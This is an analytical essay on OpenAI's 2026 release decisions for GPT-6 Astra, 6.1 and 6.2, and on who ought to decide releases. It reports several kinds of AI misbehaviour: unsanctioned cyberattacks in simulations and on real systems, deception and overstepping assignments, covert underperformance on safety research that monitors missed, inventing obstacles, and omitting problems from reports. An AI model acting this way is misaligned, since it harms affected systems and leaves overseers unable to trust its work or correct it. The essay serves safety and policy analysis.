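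AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, reports that Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a much higher rate than the 12% in OpenAI's card. The two figures may cover different scenarios or use different definitions of an attack. Under either figure, the zero from the planted-flag test did not hold in a similar situation, and the two models' ranking reversed.

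Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it correctly believed it was in a simulation, the attacks would be weak evidence of how it would treat real systems. AISI hadn't determined whether this was the case. But Anthropic's models had recently broken into real systems after deciding that they were in a simulation, so such a suspicion isn't much of a safeguard. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, pointed out that Astra had also attacked targets that it said were real.

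OpenAI knew about the problem when it widened access, since its system card summarized AISI's results. Going ahead was reasonable for most users. Few people ask ChatGPT to complete a hacking evaluation, the launch version refused advanced cyber work, and the filters that AISI had switched off were on. The risk was higher for the security professionals who would later get the advanced abilities. Stating explicitly what is off limits cut the attacks by a factor of 30, so they would be wise to do that. OpenAI could also have included such an instruction by default for that group.

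On 29 September, a day after AISI published its report, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about dots, a product whose always-on agents run on GPT-6 Astra. Such agents have more opportunities to exceed their instructions while nobody is watching. The model's uses were therefore widening while the evidence about unauthorised actions was becoming more concerning.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled before release

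OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. On 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had cancelled the release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assignment without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting its own actions.

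These two faults are worse together. If a model exceeds its authority but admits it, the user has a chance to undo the damage. Exaggerating its success wastes people's time even when the model stays within its authority. When a model does both, people may not find out that there is damage to undo.

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be a major advance over GPT-6 Astra, especially in tasks done without human help. The two faults matter most in such tasks, because a person who leaves an agent alone for several hours has to rely on its report. The expected improvement therefore strengthened the case for cancelling.

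Deception isn't one of the risks OpenAI's framework tracks. But *Path to Astra* had said that safeguards for a model with Critical cyber abilities must cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable as its predecessor, poor results on scope and honesty would count against it under that rule. OpenAI didn't say whether it based its decision on the framework or another internal standard.

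OpenAI also published no system card for GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders therefore know that the model failed, and roughly how, but not its scores, the size of the tests or the score it needed to pass. A developer that cancels a product has little commercial reason to describe its faults, and publishing nothing is normal in most industries. But the missing numbers became important seven weeks later, when OpenAI released a model with a similar fault.

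### A fault in GPT-6 Astra, found two months after release

On 4 November OpenAI revealed that GPT-6 Astra, which had been public since September, did worse work on some AI safety research without disclosing it. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

OpenAI's own account, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), says staff had noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. To measure this, the company gave Astra matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the purpose was to make models more capable, and about 10% when it was to make them safer. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The drop went along with ethical doubts about the task, and OpenAI acknowledged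 that for many such tasks, like teaching a model to evade monitoring, an open refusal would arguably have been right. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

Before the release, AISI looked for sabotage of safety research and found none. A model that quietly does mediocre work is much harder to detect than one that breaks something, because mediocre work has many innocent explanations. Distinguishing withheld effort from innocent mediocrity required a comparison between matched tasks.

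Wider access did little to reveal this fault, which OpenAI's employees noticed in their own work. Most customers never ask for safety research, so withholding Astra from the public in September would have spared them very little harm. More internal use before the launch might have revealed the fault sooner, but two months is a long time to delay a release for a fault that nobody has seen yet.

The fault matters more inside OpenAI, which wrote in August that it expected models to drive most security work soon and that it was using them to test the barriers around its own systems. If the model running such a test does a third less than it could and its report omits this, the barriers will look stronger than they are, which could distort the evidence for the next release.

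### GPT-6.2 Astra: released with known regressions

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite several regressions, which it disclosed in the model's system card, dated 17 November. These included that the model resisted jailbreaks less well and sometimes left known obstacles out of its reports on its work.

Both regressions affected things that OpenAI had used to justify releasing GPT-6 Astra. In September, OpenAI had argued that a model with Critical cyber abilities was safe to offer partly because the model refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in jailbreak tests. A small drop in that rate means a proportionally larger rise in the requests that get past the model. If the rate had fallen to 87%, for instance, the share getting past would have risen by about half, from 8.5% to 13%, and the filters around the model would have had to stop correspondingly more.

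Its cyber abilities were at least as worrying as before. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's cyber team describes a simulated company network with no deliberate way in. The institute reported on 1 December that both Astra models had compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the models' cyber safeguards were off. AISI thought the result supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. The result comes closer to the second condition, carrying out a whole attack from a general goal, than the exploit tests OpenAI had published in September.

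An agent's failure to report an obstacle is harder to deal with than a jailbreak. Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new system, can't read 300 of them, and reports that the move is complete. A filter for dangerous content would not flag that report. The user would have to check the work independently, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

A few plausible differences between the models would be respectable reasons to cancel GPT-6.1 and release GPT-6.2. GPT-6.1 had two serious faults that made each other worse, and GPT-6.2 may have had only the reporting fault. Leaving something out may also be milder than making a false claim, although the customer with 300 missing records wouldn't notice the difference. Or the same fault may have been much rarer in GPT-6.2.

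A less reassuring possibility is that OpenAI may have lowered its standard. It had given up a major release in September, and its competitors were launching new models throughout the autumn. No evidence shows that this influenced the decision, but outsiders can't rule it out without both models' scores on the same test and the pass mark. OpenAI has published neither the scores nor the pass mark for GPT-6.1.

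Repeated attempts also make a pass less convincing. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to keep building versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults, which is a sensible way to repair a model. But if tests wrongly pass an unsafe model 10% of the time, a company that produces three unsafe versions in turn and releases the first to pass has a 27% chance of releasing one of them (1 − 0.9³). The chance is higher if engineers use the failed tests to guide the repairs, since the new version may learn to do well on those tests in particular. Fresh tests for each version, like the ones OpenAI built for GPT-6 Astra after its training ended, would reduce this problem.

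### Who should decide

Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision was expensive because it came a day before the company's annual developer event, and some users reacted by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson mostly rejects the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models are, because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. That seems right, since the cancellation also left OpenAI with nothing new to sell in October.

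Jackson objects that a private company shouldn't make such decisions by itself. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its own models, and had waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had got into government medical data. Even if OpenAI behaves well, its competitors have strong incentives to use the delay to get ahead. Jackson wants a framework in which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

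A company's defenders could reply that the developer knows its model best and can act fastest. The developer cancelled GPT-6.1 without a regulator's order, and a regulator probably wouldn't have found the problem sooner. Governments also make mistakes, and the order that forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June was probably one.

Those are good arguments for letting companies cancel their own products, which hardly anyone disputes, but weaker ones for letting companies decide alone to release them. GPT-6 Astra is a better test case for that. AISI found before the launch that the model attacked outside targets in some simulations, but it had no power to delay the release or attach conditions to it. OpenAI weighed that finding against its own more favourable tests and decided to release the model.

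American lawmakers were considering a more drastic power. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) mentions growing efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Judging by its name, such a law would help in an emergency like the Hugging Face breach. It would help less in deciding whether to accept a moderate regression in a product that is better in other ways, as with GPT-6.2.

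A more modest step would be to require developers to give a body like AISI their results for cancelled models as well as released ones. California's SB 53 doesn't require public reports on cancelled models. With the scores for all three versions of Astra, a government evaluator could check whether GPT-6.2 had met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed. It could do this confidentially within days, and OpenAI wouldn't have to publish an embarrassing report on a model it never released.
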